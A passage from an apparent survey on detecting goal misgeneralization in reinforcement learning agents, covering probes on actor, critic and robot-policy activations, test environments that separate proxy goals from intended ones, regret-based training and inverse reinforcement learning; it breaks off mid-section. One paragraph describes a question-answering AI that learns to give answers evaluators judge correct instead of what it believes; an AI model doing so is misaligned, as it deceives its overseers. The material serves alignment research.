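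*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines what information the actor and critic each represent. In one example, an agent inspects items on an assembly line and earns a reward for each correct decision to accept or reject. The actor's choice depends only on whether the current item is defective, while the critic needs the number of items left, because that determines how much reward is still to come. A network that held only the information an ideal critic needs could not choose the right action.

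They then measured the information in trained networks on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. The table shows how the information changed when the actor and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one. The agents were trained with PPO, the actor-critic method that Langosco and colleagues also used.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
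| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features had specialised in actions, while the critic's had specialised in value and in how the game unfolds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that the features useful for choosing actions and for predicting returns are related but not identical, and that they can interfere with each other in a shared network.

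Oddly, the separate actor gained information about value even though nothing trained it to predict value. Garcin and colleagues found that it extracted about the same share of the value information in its observations as before, but that the observations now contained more of it. They conclude that the critic biases the policy towards experience that helps the critic learn. So the critic influences what the agent becomes, but too indirectly for anyone to infer the actor's goal from the critic's estimates. A critic that responds to the end wall does give a researcher a good hypothesis to test on the actor.

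### When the values choose the action

An agent trained by Q-learning has no separate actor. It chooses actions by their Q-values, so those values are much stronger evidence about its behaviour, and the kind of mismatch found in CoinRun cannot occur. If the mouse is at a junction with the cheese to the left and the corner to the right, and it turns right, it does so because "right" has the higher Q-value.

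As with reward bars, though, only the differences between actions matter. If the mouse prefers "right" by the same margin whether the cheese is on the left, on the right or absent, it is probably not pursuing the cheese.

Q-values can also be wrong about outcomes. A corner-seeking mouse may have a Q-value of 0.86 for the route to an empty corner where it will receive nothing. This value is wrong about the reward but correctly indicates where the mouse is heading. But if the network overestimates the value of a dead end, the mouse may enter it without being drawn to anything there. If the network also overestimates the next move, the mouse may walk back and forth and never arrive anywhere. A single set of Q-values explains only the next move, so the researcher still has to run the agent to find out whether it pursues the corner.

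### Probing for value where there is no critic

Some policies were trained without a critic, and for others the developers released only the actor. A researcher can try to recover a value estimate from such a policy by training a linear probe to predict the discounted reward that followed each moment.

Most recent work of this kind concerns vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models mostly learn by imitating demonstrations, so the results apply to reinforcement learning agents only by analogy. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks. They labelled time step *t* of a successful attempt of length *T* with 0.99<sup>*T*−1−*t*</sup>, which rises to 1 at the end, and every step of a failed attempt with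 0.

Probes on the policy π<sub>0.5</sub> explained 74% of the variation in these labels in new attempts at familiar tasks, while elapsed time alone explained 3%. In a stricter test, the researchers paired moments from the same task and time step, and the probes identified which had the higher label about 92% of the time.

This shows that the activations contain information about success, but not that the information is specific to the policy. DINOv2 and CLIP, two general-purpose image networks, reached 69% and 67%, and a random projection reached 56%. The best features in π<sub>0.5</sub> came from its image encoder, which does not receive the instruction. Much of what the probe detected may be visible in the picture, such as whether the plate is nearly in place.

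A further check supports this interpretation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the instruction but kept the image, a probe on later layers scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of pairs. With another random seed or another layer, the replacement scored slightly higher on average. A probe that tracked success at the instructed task should have consistently scored the original higher.

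They also used the probe to choose actions. At each decision they sampled 16 candidate movements from π<sub>0.5</sub>, tried each briefly in a simulator, and kept the best. Success at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, compared with 33.7% when they picked a candidate at random. The gain was smaller on a wine-rack task and practically zero on opening a drawer. But the selection rule also used the simulator's reward and gave priority to any candidate that completed the task, so the comparison does not isolate what the probe contributed. Even if the probe was responsible, the researchers were using its score, and the policy may never do so.

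The labels are a deeper problem for anyone looking for an unintended goal, because someone has to decide what counts as success. If a researcher fits a value probe to the corner-seeking mouse, using mazes with the cheese in various places and labels based on cheese, the probe will learn to decode the cheese's position from the activations. It will then assign high value to positions near the cheese, even though the mouse walks straight past it. A critic's errors at least come from the agent's own training, whereas the probe learns the researcher's definition of success afterwards.

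### Progress probes

A related method predicts how far along the agent is. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, fitted probes to the fraction of time remaining in successful demonstrations, 1 − *t*/*T*. They distinguish three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Weak decodability:** the probe works on data like the data used to fit it.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe stays correct when someone changes the inputs that the quantity depends on.
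- **Steerability:** writing a new value into the activations makes the policy act as if that value were true.

Their first probe on π<sub>0.5</sub> easily passed the weak test, accounting for 95% of the variation, but failed the strong one. When they changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the same image, the probe's reading barely changed, although the robot in the image had made no progress with the apple. They then fitted a second probe on data that included swapped instructions, labelled as zero progress. This probe responded to the change, but it accounted for only 33% of the variation on ordinary data.

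To test steerability, Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the first layer's activations to raise the probe's estimate of task completion by 20 percentage points. Probes on later layers registered no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. They tried only one direction, one layer and one size of shift, so another intervention might work.

The policy's behaviour explains why a progress reading reveals so little about the policy's goal. In a fruit-picking task, the robot was told to pick a different fruit that was also in the scene, but it reached for the original one in all 10 episodes. When the instruction stayed the same but two objects swapped positions, the robot grasped the correct one in only 3 of 18 episodes. In the other 15, it reached for the place where the object used to be.

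Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same pattern more widely. They gave four robot policies instructions that named a different visible, reachable object in a familiar scene. In simulation, the policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet in the two policies the researchers probed, a linear probe identified the newly named object almost perfectly, so anyone relying on it to tell what the policy was pursuing would have been wrong in the large majority of trials.

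That probe's task was easy because it read the activations at the positions of the instruction's own words. The instruction did affect how well the robot performed, though it seldom changed which object the robot chose. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence reduced π<sub>0.5</sub>'s success on the same set of tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%.

Progress probes are more useful for noticing that a robot is in trouble. In *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the monitor compares the probe's estimate of the time remaining with the time that should remain if the attempt were going normally:

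$$\text{alarm score} = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

Here ζ̂<sub>*t*</sub> is the probe's estimate and μ<sub>*T*</sub> is the average length of a successful attempt. A high score means the robot has fallen behind. In simulation, a failed attempt had a higher peak score than a successful one about 91% of the time, where chance is 50%, even though the probe had learned only from successes. On a real robot, the corresponding figure for single moments was 78% overall, ranging from 92% for moving a bag of candy to 26% for pouring coffee beans.

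The monitor detects delay, so it is better suited to catching capability failures than goal misgeneralization. A robot that drops the pear will fall behind schedule, but a robot told to fetch the apple may stay on schedule throughout as it smoothly places the pear on the plate instead. This is especially likely if the probe's output depends little on the instruction, as with the first probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted.

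## Test environments that separate one goal from another

Researchers discovered the fruit-picking robot's habit of reaching for the same fruit when they changed the instruction. While the instruction named the usual fruit, obeying it and repeating the habit produced the same movements. Researchers can test reinforcement learning agents similarly, by building a situation in which two possible goals require different behaviour and watching what the agent does. This measures the behavioural objective directly and requires no access to the network.

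### Designing the test

The procedure has four steps:

1. List candidate goals that lead to the same behaviour in training. For the mouse, these might be "reach the cheese" and "reach the top-right corner".
2. Build environments in which the candidates conflict, and change as little else as possible. Moving the cheese to a side passage is enough for the mouse.
3. Check that the agent is still competent, meaning that it still gets around the walls and does not wander or get stuck.
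4. Run the agent many times and count how often it serves each goal.

The third step rules out capability failures, since a mouse stuck in a dead end will miss the cheese whatever its goal is. Sometimes the score is enough to rule them out. Shah and colleagues' agent with the misleading guide scored worse than random movement usually would, and it is hard to score that low without some skill at following the guide.

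The count in the fourth step needs a baseline, because an agent can achieve a goal by accident. Suppose the cheese lies on the route to the corner in 20% of the test mazes. A mouse that ignored cheese would still collect it in 20% of runs, so only a higher figure would suggest that cheese attracts the mouse.

### Coins, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran tests of this kind on several games, training each agent on 100,000 generated levels. When they moved the coin in CoinRun from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level to a random reachable place, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

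They also estimated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident, by treating the coin as invisible. The agent hit the visible coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have attracted it slightly, although the agent mostly behaved as if the coin were not there.

Next, they trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent skipped the coin and went to the end of the level, and higher percentages reduced it further. The 100,000 layouts of platforms and enemies had not had this effect because none of them separated the coin from the end of the level. One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers counted deaths and stuck agents in the training environments but counted missed coins in the test environments, so the two figures come from different runs.

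The preference for a location was more persistent in the maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was by then often not in the exact corner. Perhaps this is because heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese, whereas a randomly placed coin in CoinRun could be anywhere along the level.

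Another maze experiment separated color from shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not succeed by learning to go to a fixed location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting mazes where it had to pass through the line to reach it. It had apparently learned to pursue yellow things more than lines. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, since "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" fit the training reward equally well.

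In the last game, the agent collected keys and used each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earned reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. Here the proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the intended goal, and the agent kept pursuing it after it stopped being useful.

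### Scoring an agent under the proxy goal

Counting outcomes works well when there are two objects and the agent reaches one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a more general measure in their 2025 study of training methods. They scored the same agent under two reward functions, the true one and one that rewards the proxy goal, although no agent trained on the proxy reward. They scored levels that distinguish the two goals separately from levels that don't.

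| Type of level | Reward used for scoring | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-distinguishing | True goal | The agent has learned the task |
| Distinguishing | True goal | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| Distinguishing | Proxy goal | The agent competently serves the proxy |

Goal misgeneralization produces a high score in the first row, a low one in the second and a high one in the third. For example, a corner-seeking mouse that ignores cheese five steps away and walks 15 steps to the corner scores 0 under the true reward and 0.86 under the proxy reward. If the score in the third row is also low, the agent has probably lost its skills.

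The researchers built three small grid environments. The first was a version of the cheese-in-the-corner maze. In the second, the cheese was on a dish in most training levels, but the cheese and dish were apart in the test levels. The episode ended as soon as the mouse reached either one, so it could not collect both. The third was a version of keys and chests. The researchers could not define a neat proxy reward for it, so they reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying, because carrying more than three is pointless in a level with three chests.

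They then varied the share of distinguishing levels in training. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture, agents misgeneralized in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent it. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore can't be relied on for other tasks.

An average can hide a lot of variation between levels. For the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore made 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but a different position for the cheese in each. They coloured each square by the agent's return when the cheese was there, which produced a map of where the agent would go for cheese. Some agents had blind spots, positions where they did badly even though they reached the cheese in most others. A test with only a few cheese positions could easily have missed these.

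The study's main theoretical result concerns regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level and *V* is the expected return under the true reward. A corner-seeking mouse has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner, but a regret of 0.95 when the cheese is five steps away in a side passage. An adversary that chooses levels to maximise regret will therefore choose mazes like the second one, and training on them will penalise the mouse for ignoring the cheese.

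Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible under any mixture of the available levels. Because the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε of return in any level. They also prove, in an earlier theorem, that ordinary training gives no such guarantee when levels that distinguish the goals are rare.

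Practical algorithms only approximate this ideal. In the corner maze, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned to seek the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while agents given ordinary training did not. The best method, which calculated each level's highest possible return exactly, was robust in all three environments at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But when the method instead estimated the highest return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The agent seldom did well by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the estimates for those levels were too low.

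### Preferences among 24 objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended the choice between a gem and a line to hundreds of pairs of objects. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach a different object, such as a red cross. The objects combined three colours with four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects, which produced another 96 agents. They left out blue as a second colour because red and blue each use one colour channel of the image, so the blue results would largely have repeated the red ones.

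To measure what these 108 agents preferred, the researchers put them in mazes with two objects. They added a colour (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond) that had never been goals in training, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object, if either, it reached first within 200 steps.

If an agent's choices are consistent, it should be possible to give every object a single score that predicts them:

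$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose that a red cross scores 2, a blue ring 1 and a black diamond 0. The agent should choose the cross over the ring with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and the ring over the diamond with the same probability. Those two probabilities imply that it should choose the cross over the diamond with probability σ(2) = 0.88. If it instead chose the cross and the diamond equally often, or preferred the diamond, no set of scores could fit all three results.

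Brown and Young tested this by fitting scores to three quarters of the pairs and using them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This average covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It excludes pairs in which the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

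This result is surprising because nothing in training required the agents to rank objects they had never seen together. It does not show that the agents represent a ranking internally, since a network might just react more strongly to some shapes and colours than to others and head for whichever object produced the stronger reaction. The scores help predict behaviour either way. They also describe an agent's behavioural objective in more detail than the name of one goal, because they include what the agent would pursue if its preferred object were missing.

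Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how much the agent favours that feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. Black, also the colour of the walls, mattered least. The preference for shape seems to conflict with the agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line, but the result depends on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. It is therefore not safe to assume that a new agent's goal will generalise by shape.

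### How earlier goals persist

Brown and Young found that an agent's earlier goals persist after it is trained on a new one. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. The two-stage agents as a whole showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first also interfered with training on the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent that already pursues red things will reach the red cross without learning anything about crosses. In some of these runs, the agent's reward did not drop when the goal changed. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

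Brown and Young use these patterns to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers *w*, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object is

$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

where φ marks which features the object has. *S* is a table, shared by all agents, that sets how easily training changes the value of each feature and how far the change spills over to other features. For each stage of training, the method raises the value of the goal by small steps towards a limit, 1/τ. If there is no second object in the training mazes, the result is approximately

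$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - V(\phi)}{\lVert S^\top \phi\rVert^2}\; S^\top \phi$$

The fraction contains the goal's shortfall, which is how far its value is still below the limit. The rest of the formula divides that shortfall among the goal's features, giving more to those that are easier to learn.

A simplified case shows why earlier goals persist. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, nothing spills over, all values start at 0, and the limit is 2.

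| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of red diamond | Value of red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

After training on the red diamond, the red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. It needs only 1 more to reach the limit, and "red" and "cross" share that increase equally. "Cross" therefore ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training, while "diamond" keeps its value. In this example, the agent would still prefer the red diamond to the red cross, even though it was trained on the cross last. When it reached one of the two, it would choose the diamond about 62% of the time.

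The full method also predicts how often the agent will reach neither object, by treating this as a third option with a value of 0. It has 57 fitted constants, which are the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared its predictions with simpler alternatives, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of error:

| Basis for the prediction | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
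|---|---|---|
| Full training history | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same goals, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Most recent goal only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

For comparison, fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's own behaviour gives an error of 0.092. The method closes more than three quarters of the gap between the equal-chance prediction's error and that figure, without observing the agent it is predicting. When the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories, the method's error was almost unchanged, at 0.153.

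The method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.03%, which seems fairer to compare with the 89.73% for fitted scores. Predictions based only on the most recent goal were 71.69% accurate. The small gap between the top two rows of the table suggests that the order of training matters less overall than individual cases might imply, or that the method does not capture the effect of that order well.

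The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent, in mazes where every goal was a combination of a colour and a shape. A goal such as "reach the corner" would require an extra feature for location. Still, the results are useful for designing tests. If an agent was trained in several stages, the list of candidate goals should include the goals from earlier stages and objects that share features with them.

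### Policies written as decision trees

Some policies can be read instead of tested. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of if-then conditions, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) explains that a person can trace how the tree reaches each decision. If none of the conditions depends on the position of the cheese, moving the cheese cannot change what the policy does in any maze, a guarantee that no number of test runs could provide for a neural network.

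*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a tree-based agent trained with its method, SYMPOL, on DistShift, a small grid in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. The goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had not learned to look for the goal or to find a way around the lava.

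The researchers then tested this interpretation by moving the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. Neural network policies also got stuck, but nobody could have predicted this by inspecting them. When the researchers retrained the agent with the goal and lava in random positions, the new decision tree contained conditions for recognising the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the altered grids.

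The study presents this as a case of goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure. The tree shows that the agent was not seeking the goal square, but not that it was seeking something else. "Follow the wall" may be better described as a habit than as a goal.

A tree is informative about an agent only if the agent runs on it. A common shortcut is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour. In the SYMPOL experiments, trees made this way often earned much less reward than the networks they came from, so reading one could give a false picture of the network. SYMPOL avoids this problem by training the tree itself. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes, including leaves.

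Decision trees perform worse than neural networks on some tasks. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL averaged −57, compared with 241 for an ordinary neural network. The trees also need inputs that a person can name, such as "lava in front". Delfosse and colleagues could read the Pong shortcut in their agent's tree because the inputs were distances between named objects. A tree whose conditions referred to single pixels would be much harder to interpret.

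### Goals missing from the list

A behavioural test can only separate the goals its designer has thought of. Moving the coin in CoinRun showed that the agent was not mainly pursuing the coin, but three other candidates remained: moving right, reaching the end of the level, and approaching a tall wall that faces left. An agent with any of these goals would run past the coin. Only the further test with the permeable wall separated "move right" from "move to the wall", and the agent walked through the wall. It could still have been pursuing another goal, such as "move away from the starting point".

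Researchers can rely less on a list of possible proxy goals if they search for levels with high regret. The search needs only the true reward and a supply of levels, so nobody has to name the proxy. Researchers can then watch what the agent does in the levels where it does badly. They still have to work out why it does badly there, since it may have the wrong goal or lack skill.

The available levels also reflect their designer's assumptions about what can vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a search that creates new levels by editing old ones. In one version, the edits could change the walls and the mouse's starting point but could not move the cheese out of the corner. Because every original training level also had the cheese there, the search could not find a level that separated reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. When the edits could put the cheese anywhere, the mouse learned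 to seek it, even with the same kind of original training levels.

Other conflicts are impossible to score, because nobody can check which goal the agent has served. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI systems that answer questions. A system could learn to report what it believes, or to give the answers its evaluators would judge correct. The two differ when the evaluators are wrong, but the evaluators cannot tell this from the answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct. Their theorem is about training, but a tester who must rely on the same evaluators would face a similar difficulty.

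Language models can help extend the list of candidates. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 a description of the cheese maze and a sample of an agent's runs, and asked how training might fail to produce the intended goal. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable, and it also raised other possible problems. The corner-seeking mouse was already a published example, and the researchers asked specifically about failures of this kind, so the figure may not hold for an unfamiliar task. Researchers can easily check such a suggestion by building the environment and running the agent in it.

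## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

After watching an agent in many test environments, an observer still has to work out which goal best explains the results. Inverse reinforcement learning does this computationally, by looking for a reward function that would explain the agent's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. For a trained agent, the inferred reward function should be its behavioural objective.

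The calculation also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, because a left turn reveals little about an agent's goal unless the observer knows what lies to the left. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes planning as deriving a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning as deriving a goal from a policy and a world model.

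### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms in 2000, for agents that act optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their central theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward *R* if and only if, for every action *a*,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

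*R* lists the reward for each state, *P<sub>π</sub>* contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, *P<sub>a</sub>* contains the same probabilities when the agent always takes action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The product (*I* − γ*P<sub>π</sub>*)<sup>−1</sup>*R* is the value of each state. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the agent's chosen action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

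Suppose an agent in a corridor of three squares always walks right and then stays at the right-hand end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem reduces to two conditions:

$$R_{\text{right}} \ge R_{\text{middle}}, \qquad 0.1\,R_{\text{middle}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{right}} \ge R_{\text{left}}$$

A reward of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere meets both conditions. So does a reward of 0.8 on the left, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, since the agent would give up a steady 0.8 for a steady 1. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. An algorithm has to choose among all the rewards that fit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) says that early algorithms chose the reward under which the observed policy most outperformed the alternatives.

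### Noisy agents and the odds between two goals

If an algorithm assumes perfect behaviour, a single wrong turn can rule out the agent's true goal. The maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for mistakes. It makes a trajectory τ, meaning a whole run of states and actions, more probable the more reward *R*(τ) it collects:

$$p(\tau \mid R) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

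Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory *e* ≈ 2.7 times as likely. In the Bayesian version, a researcher gives each candidate reward a prior probability and updates it:

$$p(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\; p(R)$$

Suppose that each CoinRun level allows only two trajectories, a walk to the left-hand end and a walk to the right-hand end. The candidate reward functions are "coin" and "right end", each of which gives a reward of 1 for reaching its target, and they start at even odds. In training, the coin is at the right-hand end. Both candidates therefore give a walk to the right the same probability, *e*/(*e* + 1) = 0.73, so observing a million levels leaves the odds even.

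Now the researcher moves the coin to the left-hand end, and the agent walks right. This has a probability of 0.73 if the agent's goal is the right end and 0.27 if its goal is the coin, so the probability that its goal is the right end rises to 73%. Each further walk to the right multiplies the odds of that goal by *e*. After three walks the odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%.

These figures depend on the size of the reward, which determines how often the agent makes mistakes under the model. With a reward of 5, one walk would be enough to reach 99.3%. A researcher can estimate the size of the reward from how consistently the agent behaves. A more serious limitation, which behavioural tests share, is that the method can't assign any probability to a goal that nobody has listed.

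### What behaviour leaves open

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour may fail to identify a reward. Representational unidentifiability arises when two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to each has this effect, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard such differences as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. (The constant is harmless only if the task goes on indefinitely. If an episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, a bonus on every step could make it worth dawdling.)

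Experimental unidentifiability arises when two goals would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in those the researcher has observed. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level are two such goals if the researcher has only seen levels where the coin is at that end. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise in the same way. The training levels do not determine which goal the agent should learn, and an observer who sees the agent only in those levels cannot tell which one it has learned.

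Other equivalent reward functions look quite different on the page. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue several ways to change a reward without changing the behaviour it explains. The best known is potential-based shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each state, with zero for states that end the episode:

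$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the agent leaves a state, it loses what it gained by entering, after discounting. Over a whole episode, only −Φ of the starting state is left, and the agent can't influence that. For example, let Φ be 0.5 on one square along the mouse's route and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.99. Entering the square adds 0.495 to the reward. Leaving it on the next move subtracts 0.5, which is worth 0.495 after one step of discounting. The best policy is the same as before, although someone reading *R′* might think the mouse was attracted to this square.

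When an action can lead to several states, only the average reward matters, so rewards of 1 and 0 for two equally likely outcomes are equivalent to 0.5 for each. Moves that are impossible in the environment can have any reward, which becomes important when a test makes them possible. For example, nothing could pass through the end wall in CoinRun's training levels, so behaviour in those levels is consistent with any reward for being on the other side.

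Skalse and colleagues propose treating ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question being asked. Shaping does not affect predictions of an optimal agent's moves, but it could mislead someone who tries to read the goal from the reward function. The ambiguity between the coin and the right-hand end is harmful for both purposes.

### Choosing the environments

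*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most early work inferred rewards from behaviour in one fixed environment. Amin and Singh instead let the experimenter choose a series of environments. If the experimenter can freely set where each action leads, their algorithm recovers the reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant, in a small (logarithmic) number of experiments. The guarantee excludes agents with a constant reward, which may behave in any way.

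A simple case shows why so few experiments can be enough. The experimenter assigns a reward of 1 to the best state and 0 to the worst, then offers the agent a choice between staying in a third state and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with probability *p* and otherwise to the worst. If the agent stays, the third state's reward is at least *p*. Each choice can halve the remaining range, so ten choices can narrow it to about 0.001.

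Amin and Singh show that when the experimenter can use only a fixed set of environments, a greedy algorithm that picks the most informative one at each step does nearly as well as the best possible selection.

These guarantees assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, including unfamiliar ones, that its reward function stays the same, and that the experimenter knows how each environment works. A trained network may well not act optimally in unfamiliar environments. The mouse has never encountered a gamble between two squares and would have no way of knowing the possible outcomes. Moving the cheese reveals less in theory, but the mouse's moves still work as they did in training, so it is more reasonable to interpret its route as a choice.

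### Mistakes that look like preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann consider what happens if we assume nothing about an agent's rationality. They describe an agent as a reward function *R* combined with a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy, π = *p*(*R*). If the planner is unknown, any reward fits any policy. A mouse that goes to a corner may want to be there and plan well. It may equally want to avoid the corner and always choose the worst action for avoiding it, or it may have no preferences and follow a fixed rule.

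Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which reward an agent is pursuing. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity, so the corner-avoiding mouse is about as simple an explanation as the corner-seeking one. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy is among the simplest explanations. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help. They conclude that some assumption about the planner or the reward has to come from outside the data.

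Their main concern is machines that infer what people want and then act on it, where a reversed reward could be disastrous. The reversal matters less for predicting an artificial agent, because a competent corner-seeker and a perfectly incompetent corner-avoider make the same moves in every maze. An observer may as well use the more natural description. The fixed rule is a more serious alternative because an agent following it may move differently from a corner-seeker in a new maze.

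Inference methods usually assume noisy rationality, which means that an agent's mistakes are random and become rarer the more reward they lose. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that inference goes wrong when an agent keeps making the same mistake. Suppose that in three test runs the cheese was in one of the blind spots that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found, and the mouse went to the corner each time. The calculation from the coin example would give "corner" a probability of 95%, even if the mouse sought the cheese when it was almost anywhere else. More runs with the cheese in that position would only increase the false confidence.

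Even two standard models of noisy behaviour can lead to different conclusions. Skalse and colleagues define the Boltzmann-rational policy as

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta A_*(s,a)}$$

where *A*<sub>*</sub> is the advantage of an action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The maximum causal entropy policy replaces *A*<sub>*</sub> with a "soft" Q-value, which is higher for actions that leave many good options open. Suppose an agent keeps away from a cliff edge, where few moves are safe. The second model may explain this without any reward for avoiding the edge, while the first may need one. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate analyse how far an agent can depart from models like these before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

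### Agents and devices

Inverse reinforcement learning can return a reward function even for a mouse that is stuck in a dead end. The comparison of agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues use, which comes from work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues in 2018, guards against this. It calculates the probability of a trajectory under each explanation by averaging over the possible rewards or the possible devices:

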